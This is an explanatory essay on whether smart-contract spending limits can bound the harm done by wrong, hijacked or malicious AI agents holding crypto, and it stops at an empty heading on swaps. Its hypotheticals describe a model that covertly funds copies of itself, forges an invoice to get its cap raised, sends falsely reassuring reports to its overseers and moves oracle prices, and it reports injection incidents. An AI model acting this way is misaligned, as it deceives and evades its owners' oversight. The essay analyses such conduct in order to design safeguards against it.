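# Can Smart Contracts Bound the Harm Done by a Wrong or Malicious AI Model?

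## Models that act through smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out according to rules in its code. Developers have begun to connect these programs to AI agents, software in which an AI model chooses actions and tools carry them out. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) lists trading, betting on prediction markets, managing pooled funds and issuing new tokens among the uses of these agents.

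An agent with money can lose it or spend it on something harmful. One safeguard is to keep the money in a smart contract that blocks any transaction outside limits the owner has chosen. The contract applies the same rules whether the model is mistaken, hijacked or hostile, so the rules should cap the damage. How well they do so depends first on what information the contract has and which actions it can block.

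### Accounts, keys and contracts

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers each keep a copy of and extend by agreeing on one batch of entries, or block, at a time. On Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for smart contracts, two kinds of account hold money. According to *Ethereum accounts*, part of the network's public documentation, an externally owned account is controlled by anyone who has its private key, a secret number usually written as 64 characters. A contract account has no private key, and only its code can move what it holds.

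For an ordinary account, the network checks that a signature matches the account, but not who made it or why. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, describes the power to sign as a bearer asset, meaning that whoever holds it can use it, like a banknote. An agent that holds the raw key to an ordinary account can therefore spend everything in the account.

A transaction is an instruction signed with such a key. It specifies a recipient, an amount and a maximum fee, and includes a serial number that prevents the same signed transaction from running twice. If the recipient is a contract, a data field specifies which of the contract's functions to run and with what inputs. Many tokens are contracts. USDC, which the company Circle issues and redeems for dollars, is a contract that stores a table of balances. A transaction that sends USDC calls a function in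 that contract to lower the sender's balance and raise the payee's.

A wallet usually means an app for using an account. A smart contract wallet keeps the money in a contract account, whose code determines which requests are carried out. Suppose a small research firm keeps 10,000 USDC in such a wallet, with a limit of 200 per day, and lets an agent buy data with it. When a request for 5,000 arrives, the code adds 5,000 to the day's spending and compares the total with 200. The check fails because the total is over the limit.

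In Solidity, the language most Ethereum developers use to write contracts, the usual command for such a condition is `require`. According to Solidity's *Expressions and Control Structures*, a failed `require` makes the network revert every change the call has made, because there is no safe way to continue when an expected effect has not occurred. The firm still has its 10,000 USDC, but the sender loses the fee for the computation already done, as Cyfrin, a contract auditing firm, notes. Because the reversal includes earlier steps, a contract can also run several steps, check the result and cancel them all. If the request came from another contract, that contract may catch the failure and continue running, but the wallet's changes stay reversed.

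The code can compare only what is on the ledger or in the request. It cannot check what the firm ordered or whether the price was fair unless an oracle, a service that reports outside facts to contracts, supplies the relevant data.

### One payment, from output to settlement

Say the agent owes a data supplier 40 USDC. The model writes text that names a payment tool, the supplier's address and the amount. The text alone doesn't move any money, and it has no effect if the model's output isn't connected to a tool.

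The agent's software converts the text into a request in the format the blockchain expects. The result is hard to read because four bytes identify the function and the rest gives the address and the amount as long strings of digits and letters padded with zeros. *Transactions*, also from Ethereum's documentation, warns of "blind signing", where a person approves such a request without being able to tell what it does. Some wallets now translate the request into plain language before the person approves it.

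The transaction then needs a signature. The agent's own software, a separate service, or a person may hold the key. Algithami sorts existing systems partly by who holds it: some agents only read the ledger, some prepare transactions for someone else to approve, some act under delegated authority, and some sign on their own. When an agent signs on its own, only a contract's rules, if there are any, limit what it can do with the money.

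A contract account cannot start a transaction, so an ordinary account submits the signed request to the wallet. The wallet's code checks the signature and the daily total, then calls the USDC contract, which moves 40 USDC from the firm's balance to the supplier's. These steps happen when a validator, one of the computers that run the network, takes the transaction from the pool of pending ones and puts it in a block. The block later becomes "finalized". After that, according to *Transactions*, only an attack on the whole network costing many billions of dollars could change it.

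### Where a limit can sit

The easiest way to set a limit is to write it into the model's instructions, the text it reads before it starts work. The firm might write "never spend more than 200 USDC a day". Instructions can also carry limits that are hard to put into code, such as "buy only data we need for the current project". But these limits depend on the model to apply them, and it can misread or disregard them. An outsider who gets text in front of the model may also cause it to ignore them. The firm, or anyone else with access to the agent's settings, can rewrite the instructions at any time.

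An off-chain check is ordinary code, run on the firm's server or a wallet company's, that compares the request with a rule before the transaction reaches the blockchain. Clever wording doesn't change how the code applies the rule. The check can also use data that a contract can't easily access, such as a sanctions list or last month's invoices. However, anyone who runs the software or breaks into it can switch the check off. It also can't stop a transaction if someone obtains the signature without going through the check.

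An on-chain limit is part of the contract that holds the money. The contract runs the same code whoever submits the request, so a stolen signing key does not get around the limit. Neither the model nor the wallet company can get an exception by asking, and an owner can get one only if the contract provides for it, for instance through an admin key whose holder can change the rules. This protection requires the money to be in a real contract account. Ethereum also lets an ordinary account borrow a contract's code, but according to *Ethereum accounts*, the account can change or clear that arrangement with a new authorization. An agent that holds the account's private key could therefore remove its own limit.

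### Circle's agent wallets

It can be hard to tell from the outside which sort of limit a product has. Circle launched wallets for AI agents in May 2026, as part of a set of command-line tools for agents. The owner can cap how much USDC and EURC, Circle's euro token, the wallet moves per transaction, per day, per week and per month. If the owner sets no cap, the default is 100 USDC a month. Allowlists and blocklists control which addresses the wallet can pay and which contracts it can call. In its guide to these policies, Circle writes that "Circle rejects requests that exceed a limit or violate an address rule."

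Circle describes these policies as checks on requests sent through Circle. A contract could enforce them, since Circle requires agent wallets to be smart contract accounts, according to its notes on withdrawals. But two Circle pages describing its smart contract accounts don't mention a spending cap. The overview lists fee sponsorship, batching and flexible ownership as features, and an older page on the wallet contract lists a single owner and batching.

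Two details suggest that the policies are off-chain checks. A global cap applies across all supported Ethereum-compatible networks, and a contract on one network cannot directly read spending on another, so presumably a server keeps the running total. Changing a cap also requires a one-time code sent by email, which a contract cannot check by itself. Circle may have put some rule in a contract without documenting it, but an owner has no reason to rely on that.

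Token contracts let a holder approve another address, the spender, to collect tokens up to a set amount, called an allowance. Circle warns in the guide that a spender can use an existing allowance outside Circle, without any of these checks. A cap in the wallet's own code could miss the same payment too, because the token contract normally pays the spender without running the wallet's code. Circle's remedy is to count each approval at its full amount when the agent submits it. But Circle's *agent-wallet-policy* (2026), a set of instructions for agents, tells them not to claim that approvals are capped unless they can confirm that approvals are counted this way.

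There are other gaps to know about:

- The amount caps cover USDC and EURC, while the wallets also hold ether and other tokens.
- A contract allowlist looks at the contract the agent calls and ignores the spender in an approval. With USDC on the list, the agent can approve anybody unless the owner adds a recipient rule.
- Wallets that a user imports from a private key bypass the spending policies altogether.

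The check can still help against a bad model. Circle splits the signing key into two shares, requires both to sign, and shows neither to the agent. If Circle's servers take part in every signature, as that design suggests, the agent has no obvious way to sign without them. Circle also says that it cannot move the funds alone. The owner has to trust Circle's software and staff, and the security of an email inbox.

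In one version of its instructions for agents, Circle has the agent start the change of limits, ask the owner for the six-digit code sent by email, and enter it. Unless the email states the change, the owner could unknowingly approve a higher cap than the one the agent described. *agent-wallet-policy* has the owner run the command in their own terminal, which is better, but an agent with access to the owner's email could still read the code.

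Polygon, which runs an Ethereum-compatible network, instead describes an agent tool that keeps spending limits in the smart wallet. According to Polygon's *Setup and wallets*, the owner chooses caps per token and contract allowlists when creating the wallet. If the deployed code matches that description, the limits would survive a failure of the company's servers.

### Wrong, compromised and malicious models

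The research firm's wallet, with its 10,000 USDC and its cap of 200 a day, can meet trouble from three kinds of model.

A wrong model can make a harmful mistake without anyone intending harm. For example, if the supplier bills 40.00 USDC and the model drops the decimal point, the agent requests a payment of 4,000 USDC, which the wallet rejects.

A model is compromised when an outsider has taken over or deceived it or the software around it. For example, an attacker hides a false notice on a web page that the supplier has a new payment address. The agent reads the page and sends its next payment of 40 USDC to that address. The payment goes through because it is under the cap, but an allowlist of approved recipients would have stopped it.

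A malicious model has a harmful goal of its own and may look for the worst action available to it. In this example, the model's goal is to run a copy of itself on rented computers without the firm's knowledge. It reads the wallet's code, finds the cap of 200 USDC a day, and sends that amount daily to a hosting company that doesn't vet its customers. If nobody is monitoring the wallet, it will be empty in 50 days.

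The contract treats the three alike because it cannot distinguish between them. Putting the limit there is attractive because nobody has to diagnose the model first. But the contract also cannot distinguish a harmful payment from a good one if both follow its rules.

Marino and Juels divide AI harm in a similar way, into error, misuse and misalignment, but they draw the boundaries differently. Their misuse category includes owners who deliberately set an agent to do harm, and a limit that the owner chose offers little protection against the owner. Their misalignment category includes models that take harmful shortcuts to reach a badly stated goal. Such a model may have no hostile aim, but if it searches for ways around the rules, the wallet needs to withstand that search as it would a malicious model's.

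Their list of incidents includes fairly clear cases of the first two kinds. An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 worth of a token but sent $450,000 worth. Another, AIxbt, sent an attacker about $100,000 in ether after a command injection attack, in which an outsider inserts commands that the agent carries out. The evidence for the malicious kind is thinner. Their closest example is an agent at Alibaba that opened hidden network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency without human instruction. This is alarming, but it does not establish that the model had a harmful goal.

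### Why the limit has to come first

If Lobstar Wilde had made its mistake with a bank card, its owner could have called the bank. Banks can hold a suspicious payment or freeze the account that received it. Marino and Juels note that conventional payments can often be reversed, for example when the money went to the wrong recipient. A card's spending limit is therefore one protection among several, and a bank can set it loosely because it can correct some mistakes later.

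Most of those later protections are missing on a blockchain. Algithami compares a blockchain transaction with a request to an ordinary web service, and lists permanent financial loss as the result of an error in the transaction. If the firm can identify the owner of the address that received its money, it could ask for the money back, but the owner might refuse.

The one exception is dollar tokens, whose issuers can block an address and freeze, or in some cases confiscate, what it holds. An exchange may also stop a thief who tries to turn tokens into cash. But somebody has to notice in time, the issuer has to agree to act, and the thief must not have already swapped the tokens for something else, such as ether, which has no issuer. Marino and Juels add that dollar tokens remain popular with money launderers despite these powers, which suggests that the powers are limited.

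If the wallet wrongly refuses a payment to the data supplier, the firm usually loses only a small fee and some time, and it can try again. But if the wallet wrongly pays, the firm loses the whole amount once the block is final, unless someone freezes the money.

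## What it means to bound a failure, and the argument that contracts can

The idea of using a simple program to restrain something clever predates AI agents that hold money. In July 2016, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, published *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More*. Cryptoeconomics is the design of rules and payments that keep a blockchain working even when its users are selfish. Research on existential risk, or x-risk, studies threats to humanity's survival, including advanced AI. Buterin wrote that both groups were trying to control a complex and clever system with "a very simple and dumb system whose properties once created are inflexible".

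In his AI example, the simple system is a utility function, a formula for scoring outcomes, and the AI tries to maximize the score. An AI told to cure cancer might conclude that killing everyone is the most reliable method. If its designers ruled that out, it might freeze everyone instead. On a blockchain, the simple system is the code, and people look for uses of it that its developers didn't intend. The example that summer was The DAO, an investment fund that ran on an Ethereum contract. Its code allowed people to use a function for splitting the fund in a way the developers hadn't intended.

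Buterin described AI safety as people with an IQ of 150 trying to control agents with an IQ of 6,000, and cryptoeconomics as agents with an IQ of 5 trying to control people with an IQ of 150. The numbers aren't serious, but the difference between the two cases matters because a rule that has held up against human thieves may not hold up against a much more capable AI.

He thought it was impossible to prove in general that a system is honest, but possible to prove narrower claims about it. For example, a developer could prove that a certain action always takes at least seven days, or that a fund's curators can block it for 48 hours. Both claims hold regardless of what the person requesting the action wants.

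The essay encourages two fields to learn from each other, but doesn't claim that a contract could cap the harm done by an AI. *From Asimov’s Laws to Ethereum’s Protocol* (2023), the agenda of a workshop on crypto and AI alignment, takes up the essay's comparison of the two fields in its opening. Buterin's advice has since become more concrete. *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026) suggests letting a language model spend up to $100 a day from an Ethereum wallet without approval, and having a person confirm anything riskier. Buterin hopes that people and models make different mistakes, so that each catches some of the other's.

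### What counts as a bound

A bound is a ceiling on harm that holds for every sequence of actions the model could take. To state one, the owner has to choose a measure of harm, a period to add it up over, and a figure for the ceiling. In symbols, let S be the set of all sequences of actions open to the model, and let h(s) be the total harm that a sequence s does. Then B is a bound if

h(s) ≤ B for every s in S.

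A single sequence with more harm than B refutes the claim, even if the model is very unlikely to choose it.

The research firm's wallet holds 10,000 USDC and has a cap of 200 a day. If we measure harm as the USDC that leaves the wallet in a day, the ceiling is 200. Even without a cap, a wallet can't pay out more than it holds, so a limit is only useful if it lowers the ceiling to an amount the owner can accept.

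A bound limits harm but doesn't necessarily prevent it. The firm's cap lets a payment of 40 USDC go to a thief, and only limits how much the thief can get. Preventing an act completely is the special case where the bound is zero.

A low expected loss isn't a bound either. Suppose an agent without a cap has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of losing the whole 10,000 USDC. Its expected loss is 1 USDC a day. Another agent has the 200 USDC cap but loses the full 200 once every 20 days on average, for an expected loss of 10 USDC a day. The uncapped agent loses less on average, so a firm that could easily replace 10,000 USDC might reasonably prefer it. The cap is worth more to a firm that couldn't survive losing 10,000 USDC, or that doesn't trust the 1 in 10,000 estimate.

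That estimate would probably come from testing, which measures how often a model fails. Algithami notes that a language model's output can vary even when its input stays the same, so a tester has to run it many times and count the failures. If testing finds one wrong payment in 10,000, the agent makes 100 payments a day, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong payment within a year is about 97 percent. The rate also applies only to situations like those tested. An attacker who finds a message that fools the model can send it repeatedly, and a malicious model could behave well throughout the test. A bound doesn't depend on the failure rate, so these problems don't affect it.

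Whether a limit is exact also depends on when it is checked. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes a monitor that halts an AI agent once it has used up its budget, regardless of what the agent does. But the cost of a language model call depends on how much text the model processes, and the monitor can measure this only after the call ends, so the last call can go over budget. The paper therefore lists cost ceilings as approximate, while a limit on the number of calls can be exact. A smart contract can enforce an exact ceiling on payments because it compares each request with the limit before any money moves.

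### A coffee subscription and a signature that lasts too long

An owner may care about more than the amount. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who asks a shopping agent to buy a coffee subscription from a shop called Bean & Byte. The agent may pay at most 25 USDC, on Base, an Ethereum-compatible network, by Friday. The agent asks the wallet to sign a permit, a message that creates an allowance without the owner sending a transaction. The permit lists the shop's address, an amount of 25 USDC and a Friday deadline.

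Everything the wallet displays matches the request. If the wallet simulates the permit, the simulation shows no change in the balance, because creating an allowance doesn't move money. But the deadline only restricts when someone can submit the permit to the token contract. The allowance itself has no end date, and its holder can choose where the money goes, so a thief who steals the shop's key next month can send the 25 USDC to any address.

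To describe the problem exactly, You and colleagues define a mandate as a list of what the owner has approved:

M = (c, a, Y, κ, [t₀, t₁])

Here c is the blockchain, a is the asset, Y is the set of addresses that may receive money, κ is the most they may receive in total, and t₀ and t₁ are the start and end of the allowed period. The meaning of the mandate, written ⟦M⟧, is the set of all sequences of transfers that total at most κ and in which each transfer is on chain c, in asset a, to an address in Y, and within the allowed period.

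The authority closure of a signed object, written Auth(σ), is the set of all sequences of transfers out of the owner's account that someone holding the object σ could cause. The definition assumes the worst about everyone involved. The agent, the shop and the service that submits the payment may all be hostile and work together. They can decide when to submit the object, try it repeatedly, and split the amount. But they have no other signature from the owner. The object refines the mandate, meaning that it stays within what the owner approved, if

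Auth(σ) ⊆ ⟦M⟧.

The object must make possible only what the owner allowed. The coffee permit fails this condition because its closure includes a transfer of 25 USDC to a stranger next month. It fails even though the shop is honest and would probably never make that transfer.

The permit caps the loss at 25 USDC, but it breaks the mandate's terms on recipient and time. An owner who thinks the matter ends on Friday may later spend or move money without allowing for the 25 USDC that someone can still collect.

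### Name, cap, expire

From these definitions You and colleagues derive a theorem about which signed objects can ever respect a mandate. It applies to the 13 kinds of object they study, and to mandates with a limited set of payees, a cap and an end date, where the owner has more money than the cap. An object that gives any power over tokens can refine such a mandate only if it meets three conditions:

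- The signed message, or contract code that the wallet trusts, fixes who can receive the money.
- The signed message limits the total amount.
- The transfer can take place only within the mandate's period.

Each of the three conditions is necessary. If the recipient is open, a hostile holder can send the money to a stranger. If the total is open, the holder can take more or repeat the payment until the total exceeds the cap. If the time is open, the holder can act before the mandate starts or after it ends. In each case, the closure contains at least one sequence that the mandate forbids. The three conditions aren't quite sufficient, because the chain and the asset must also be right.

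As a result, an ordinary approval or permit cannot be safe in this sense, whatever numbers it contains, because the spender picks the recipient. Even a signed transfer to the right shop for the right amount is unsafe if the agent holds on to it, because it stays valid until a transaction with the same serial number goes through. An authorization in the ERC-3009 format, which USDC supports, can be safe because the owner signs the recipient, the amount and the period, and the token contract accepts each authorization only once.

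The definition applies to one signed object at a time, or to a pair. Two ERC-3009 authorizations for the same coffee, each for 25 USDC, would let the shop collect 50 USDC, though either alone fits the mandate. You et al. include such pairs in their tests, but their model leaves out the owner's other signatures. An agent's total spending can be bounded only if something keeps a running total across all its signatures, as the firm's wallet contract does for each day's payments.

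### Testing the definition against contract code

Closure, a program built by You and colleagues, works out what an object would allow before the wallet signs it. It computes the chain, the asset, the possible recipients, the total amount and the period, and compares each with the mandate. If the object involves contract code that Closure doesn't know, it assumes the code allows anything and refuses to let the wallet sign.

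To test Closure, they generated 2,130 signed objects, some correct and some containing a mistake or a deliberate trick, such as a wrong decimal place or a lookalike address. They ran 62,979 short attack programs against copies of the real contracts, with a few parts substituted. A typical attack submitted a permit immediately and spent the allowance 30 days after the mandate had ended. They counted an object as violating if any attack caused a transfer outside the mandate, and 1,680 of the objects were violating.

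Of the 1,680 violating objects, 265 passed both of two common checks. One check compares the displayed payee, amount, asset, chain and expiry with the mandate, and the other accepts only approved addresses and rejects unlimited allowances. Ninety of the 265 were permits and similar objects like the one in the coffee example. In one case, an attack collected 285.09 USDC 30 days after the mandate had ended. The other 175 took effect too early, authorized the same payment twice, or narrowly exceeded the mandate. Some exceeded the cap by only a few of the token's smallest units, which matters more for a proof than for the owner's finances. Simulating the intended payment, another widely used check, did worse and let through 840 of the 1,680. Closure rejected all 1,680 and accepted all 450.

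A perfect score is less impressive when the same people wrote the checker and the attacks. If they had overlooked a way to misuse an object, both programs would probably have missed it. You and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also had an automated tool compose its own attacks on a sample of 71 objects. It found violations in 49 of the 56 bad objects and none in the objects Closure had accepted. They then weakened Closure's rules one at a time, in 22 ways. Their test objects exposed 21 of the changes, and the other made no practical difference. These results make a shared oversight less likely, though the automated tool reused some of their code for submitting and spending.

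The researchers chose the kinds of mistake and made 30 objects of each kind in each suitable format, so the figure of 265 also isn't an estimate of how often such objects occur in practice. The model assumes that the token contracts and other contracts involved are correct, that nobody steals the owner's key, and that an ordinary transfer takes effect as soon as the wallet signs it.

Closure is an off-chain check, about 230 lines of code that run in the wallet. It decides what to sign, and the token contract then enforces the signed terms. The result holds only if the agent cannot sign without going through Closure. But according to You and colleagues, the guarantee "does not depend on agent behavior", because it concerns the signed object. The argument for smart contracts as a safeguard extends this claim from one signature to everything an agent does.

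### The argument in six premises

The argument starts from a measure of harm and a ceiling, both chosen by the owner. It has six premises:

1. Coverage: every harmful act must pass through the contract.
2. Rule: the contract's rule refuses every sequence of acts whose harm exceeds the ceiling.
3. Information: the facts that the rule consults are true.
4. Code: the program carries out the rule correctly, and the blockchain runs the program.
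5. Control: neither the model nor anyone who hijacks it can change the rule.
6. Response: where an allowance refills, someone cuts it off in time.

It follows that the harm stays at or below the ceiling. To prove this for a case without a refill, suppose the agent did more harm than the ceiling allows. Some act must have taken the total above the ceiling. By Coverage, that act reached the contract as a request. By Control, the rule in force was still the one the owner had chosen. By Rule and Information, that rule, applied to true facts, refuses the request. By Code, the contract did refuse it, so the act never took place, which contradicts the assumption that it did.

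The response premise is necessary when the count resets, as it does each midnight in the firm's wallet. The first five premises then set a ceiling of 200 USDC a day, but no ceiling on the total if the firm keeps topping up the wallet. An overall ceiling also requires somebody to stop the agent within a known number of days. The response premise is unnecessary for a single allowance that never refills.

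Each premise can fail on its own in the firm's case. Coverage is false if the agent also has the company credit card, because it can then spend money without using the wallet. Rule is false if the firm wants to stay under 200 USDC a day but the rule only caps each payment at 200, because the agent can make ten payments in a day. A dollar cap on ether payments needs a price, and if the contract receives a tenth of the true price, it will allow payments worth ten times the cap. Code is false if a bug resets the daily count. Control is false if the agent can use the admin key to raise the cap. Response is false if the only person who can stop the agent is away for a month.

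The argument's premises are fairly modest if the owner counts only USDC leaving the wallet as harm, but they are much harder to meet if harm also includes leaks of the firm's secrets. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin warns that an agent can leak personal data through transactions, and suggests also limiting their number, their amounts and the data attached to them. His $100 daily limit caps the loss of money, but a one-cent payment could carry a password in its data field.

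Harm to other people is even harder to bound. If the firm's agent rents computers for a copy of itself, the firm's financial loss stays under its ceiling, but no ceiling in USDC limits the harm the copy might do. Anyone who says a contract "bounds the harm" should specify which harm, because all six premises can be true under a narrow measure that leaves out what the owner was most worried about.

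### Earlier and broader versions

Much of this reasoning comes from computer security. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) examined how the US Air Force could securely let people with different security clearances share one computer and write programs for it. The main threat was a malicious user who already had access and could use the machine itself to look for weaknesses. Screening everyone to the highest level would have removed this threat by definition, but the Air Force couldn't afford to do this for many of its systems.

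Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data against a record of what the user may access. It had to be tamper-proof, run every time, and be small enough for people to analyse and test. Being tamper-proof corresponds to Control, and running every time corresponds to Coverage. Being small makes it possible to establish Code. Operating systems of the time had more than 100,000 instructions, and much of that code could reach any part of the memory, so checking all of it was hopeless. A contract that only enforces a spending limit can be far shorter.

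Anderson also wanted a formal statement of what "secure" meant before anyone built the system, and the Rule premise provides one here. A spending limit also needs the Information premise, because it may depend on prices from outside the machine, and the Response premise, because its allowance may refill.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) extends the approach beyond blockchains and includes a mathematical proof. It proposes that an agent work inside a sealed software environment, the Airlock, where the agent can affect the outside world only through approved tools. Before each use of a tool, the agent must supply a proof that the action will keep to the agreed terms whatever happens. The Airlock checks this proof and runs the action only if the proof is correct. The agent has to find the proof, which may take a lot of work, but checking it is easy, so the owner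 doesn't have to trust the agent.

In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a trip for at most 2,000 euros and get a visa. The agent may send the passport only to the consulate. When an email instructs the agent to send the passport to another address, the agent tries to comply, but the Airlock blocks it because the address isn't approved. The Airlock can do this without recognizing the email as an attack, and it would do the same if the agency had designed its agent to steal passports.

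Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the terms hold at every moment, for any sequence of requests and supposed proofs, if four assumptions are true:

- The proof checker accepts only correct proofs.
- The description of each tool covers everything that can happen while the tool runs.
- The system starts in a state that meets the terms, and its own automatic steps preserve them.
- The Airlock runs its procedure as specified.

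The proof shows that the terms hold at the start and that every permitted action preserves them, so they hold throughout. A wallet's daily cap holds for the same reason, since the day's total starts at zero and no accepted payment takes it over the cap.

None of the four assumptions is about the agent. Ciliberto and colleagues contrast this with training, which can make an agent more likely to comply but can't guarantee it. They also point out that enforcement can't fix an agreement with the wrong terms. Their own example has this weakness where the family asks for good hotels. No formula defines a good hotel, so both sides appoint an "expert", which can be an AI model with a fixed prompt, and treat its rating as the truth. The Airlock can then guarantee that the agent books only hotels rated 7 or higher, but a hotel with that rating might still be bad.

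Ciliberto and colleagues distinguish their system from a smart contract, which governs only what happens on a blockchain. Their system has wider Coverage because it also governs bookings and documents, but the parties have to trust the sealed environment and the descriptions of outside services. A smart contract relies instead on the blockchain's many computers to run the code, and many of its rules need no outside facts.

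### Where the model comes back in

The six premises include nothing about the model's competence, honesty or training, and the derivation uses no such facts. If the premises are true, the ceiling holds even if the model is wrong, compromised or malicious.

But the model can affect whether the premises are true. Control is the clearest example. Suppose that only the firm's owner can raise the cap, and the contract has no bugs. The agent writes to the owner that a supplier needs a deposit of 3,000 USDC by noon, attaches a convincing invoice, and asks for a higher limit. If the owner agrees, the model has made Control false by persuading the owner to raise the cap. It could also undermine Response by sending reassuring reports to the person who is supposed to notice a problem. With enough money to trade, it might even move the market price that an oracle reports.

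Code usually fails differently. A bug is there from the day the contract goes live, so the premise was false all along, but the bug may do no harm for years because nobody finds it. A more capable model might find it in an afternoon. The same goes for an overlooked permission or a loophole in the rule. The owner would have taken a long record without losses as evidence that the premises were true, when it showed only that the models so far hadn't found the flaw.

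Doubts about the premises also add up. If the owner is 99 percent sure of each of the six, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 6 percent. The argument puts a ceiling on the loss only if all six premises hold. If one is false, a model that makes random mistakes will often miss the weak point, but a malicious model may look for it.

Ciliberto and colleagues say that their assumptions need justifying only once for a given system, before anyone chooses an agent. This is right when the justification is a proof covering every possible input, because the proof doesn't get weaker as models improve. It is less convincing when the justification is a test, an audit or a record of failed attacks, because these depend on how capable the attackers were. A one-time justification also doesn't cover people who can change the rules, since a better model might persuade them. An owner who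 replaces the agent's model with a stronger one should therefore recheck any assumptions that depend on such evidence or such people, even if the contract hasn't changed.

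## The limits a contract can enforce and the largest loss each allows

A contract can restrict an agent by checking a few facts: the payment amount, the recipient's address, the function the agent calls, the time, and totals the contract keeps itself. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) lists the controls an agent's wallet should support, which are spending caps, time limits, asset restrictions, counterparty allowlists, a way to revoke the agent's authority, and a threshold above which a person must approve. Gong wants the hard limits as close to the wallet as possible, but judging whether a supplier is suitable, and not just on the allowlist, often stays off-chain.

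A hypothetical vault shows how much loss each limit allows. The vault is a contract that holds $1,000,000 in USDC and lets an agent spend up to $20,000 per payment and $100,000 per calendar day. In this example, the agent goes wrong, and the owner notices after 72 hours and stops it at once. The losses calculated from these figures are worst cases, which a malicious model could cause if it read the contract and picked the worst moment to start.

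### How an owner attaches a limit

MetaMask, which makes an Ethereum wallet app, lets the owner of a smart contract account delegate authority to another account, such as an agent's. The owner can attach conditions, which MetaMask calls caveats. A separate contract, called a caveat enforcer, checks each condition when the agent uses the delegation. MetaMask's *Types*, a reference page for developers, lists conditions on the contracts an agent may call, the functions it may use, the inputs it may give those functions, and the amounts it may transfer. The owner can combine several conditions, and an action must meet all of them.

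The SpendPermissionManager, a contract from the exchange company Coinbase, has a narrower purpose. An account owner signs a permission that gives one address, the spender, an allowance in one type of token. When the spender requests tokens, the contract checks the amount against the allowance and then calls the owner's account to move them. Coinbase deliberately avoided ERC-4337, the usual standard for smart contract wallets, because under it a "paymaster", a contract that pays network fees for users, could take the owner's tokens as fees.

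Each limit of this kind applies to one permission, not to the whole account. Coinbase gives each permission a "salt", an arbitrary number that distinguishes it from others with identical terms. So signing two permissions with the same terms presumably doubles the allowance, as with the two coffee authorizations. The sums below assume that the vault's caps cover everything that leaves it.

### Caps on the amount

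To cap each payment, the contract stores one number and rejects any payment above it, without keeping a record of earlier ones. With only the $20,000 cap, fifty payments empty the vault. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so this takes ten minutes at one payment per block, and less if blocks hold several. The cap limits the loss from a single large mistake but does very little against a model that repeats the mistake or intends harm.

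A cap per period requires the contract to keep a running total, as the research firm's wallet does. In MetaMask's version, the total resets when a new period starts, and unused allowance doesn't carry over. Coinbase states the period in seconds, and its reference page gives an example of 86,400 seconds (one day) with a start time of zero. These settings reset the total at midnight UTC, since Ethereum counts time from midnight UTC on 1 January 1970.

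The reset makes the worst case larger than it looks. Suppose the vault's agent goes wrong at 11 pm on Monday. It spends $100,000 before midnight and another $100,000 just after. By 11 pm on Thursday, when the 72 hours are over, it has used the allowances of Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. If it may pay any address, it can have sent a thief $400,000 in twenty payments, although 72 hours is only three days. For a vault holding V, a cap of C per period of length P, and a fault that lasts for a time T, the largest loss is

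L = min(V, C × (⌈T/P⌉ + 1)),

where ⌈T/P⌉ means T/P rounded up to a whole number. A model that errs at random would rarely hit the worst hour, but an attacker can wait for it.

A contract could instead add up the payments of the previous 24 hours before allowing each new one. The loss then stays at $300,000, as long as the owner stops the agent before the 72 hours are over. However, the contract has to store the amount and time of each recent payment, and blockchain storage costs money.

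Another way to avoid the jump at midnight is to release the allowance gradually. In an example from MetaMask, an app may spend 1 USDC at once and a further 0.1 USDC each second, up to a maximum of 2 USDC, reached after ten seconds. For the vault, $100,000 a day is about $1.16 a second. But the agent keeps what it doesn't use. If it spends only $20,000 a day for ten days, it builds up $800,000 of unused allowance, and it can take all of that as soon as it goes wrong, unless the owner has set a lower maximum.

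A lifetime cap limits total spending and never resets. If the owner sets it at $150,000, the loss can't exceed that amount, whether the owner notices the problem after 72 hours or after a year. But an agent that normally spends $50,000 a day will reach the cap in three days and have to wait for a new permission, and an owner who has to sign one twice a week may start signing without reading.

The table shows how the largest loss from the vault depends on the type of cap and on how long the fault lasts. The cap of $20,000 per payment applies in every row.

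| Further cap | Stopped within 1 hour | Stopped within 72 hours | Stopped within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $100,000 per calendar day | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $100,000 in any 24 hours | $100,000 | $300,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $150,000 in total | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |

All of these caps count units of a token. Coinbase's reference page defines the allowance in the token's smallest unit and gives a 1 followed by 18 zeros as its example. That amount is one ether, but it is a trillion dollars in USDC, which has only six decimal places. A developer who copies the example for USDC has in effect set no cap. A dollar cap on a token like ether also depends on a reported price.

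### Lists of payees, tokens and functions

An allowlist restricts where money can go. Token payments need more than one list, because the vault calls the token's contract and passes the payee as an input.

The owner therefore needs three checks: that the agent calls the USDC contract, that it uses the transfer function, and that the payee in the input is on the list. MetaMask has a separate caveat for each, named allowedTargets, allowedMethods and allowedCalldata ("calldata" means the inputs of a call). With only the first check, the agent could pay anyone or approve a stranger as a spender. A Circle contract allowlist without a recipient rule has the same gap.

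Suppose the vault's agent may pay only five suppliers. An outsider who has fooled the agent can no longer direct money to a new address, which stops the most obvious kind of theft. The worst-case loss is still $400,000, because the caps are unchanged and a supplier could be working with the attacker or could have lost its key to a thief. If the owner trusts all five suppliers to return overpayments, the loss falls to whatever they can't or won't return, but that lower figure depends on the owner's judgement of the suppliers, and the contract doesn't enforce it.

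Gong points out that on-chain controls can be rigid, expensive and too public for a company's internal policies. Anyone can read a list of suppliers stored in a contract, so a thief can look for the one with the weakest security. The limits on amounts are also public, so an attacker can plan to stay below them.

### Swaps and slippage

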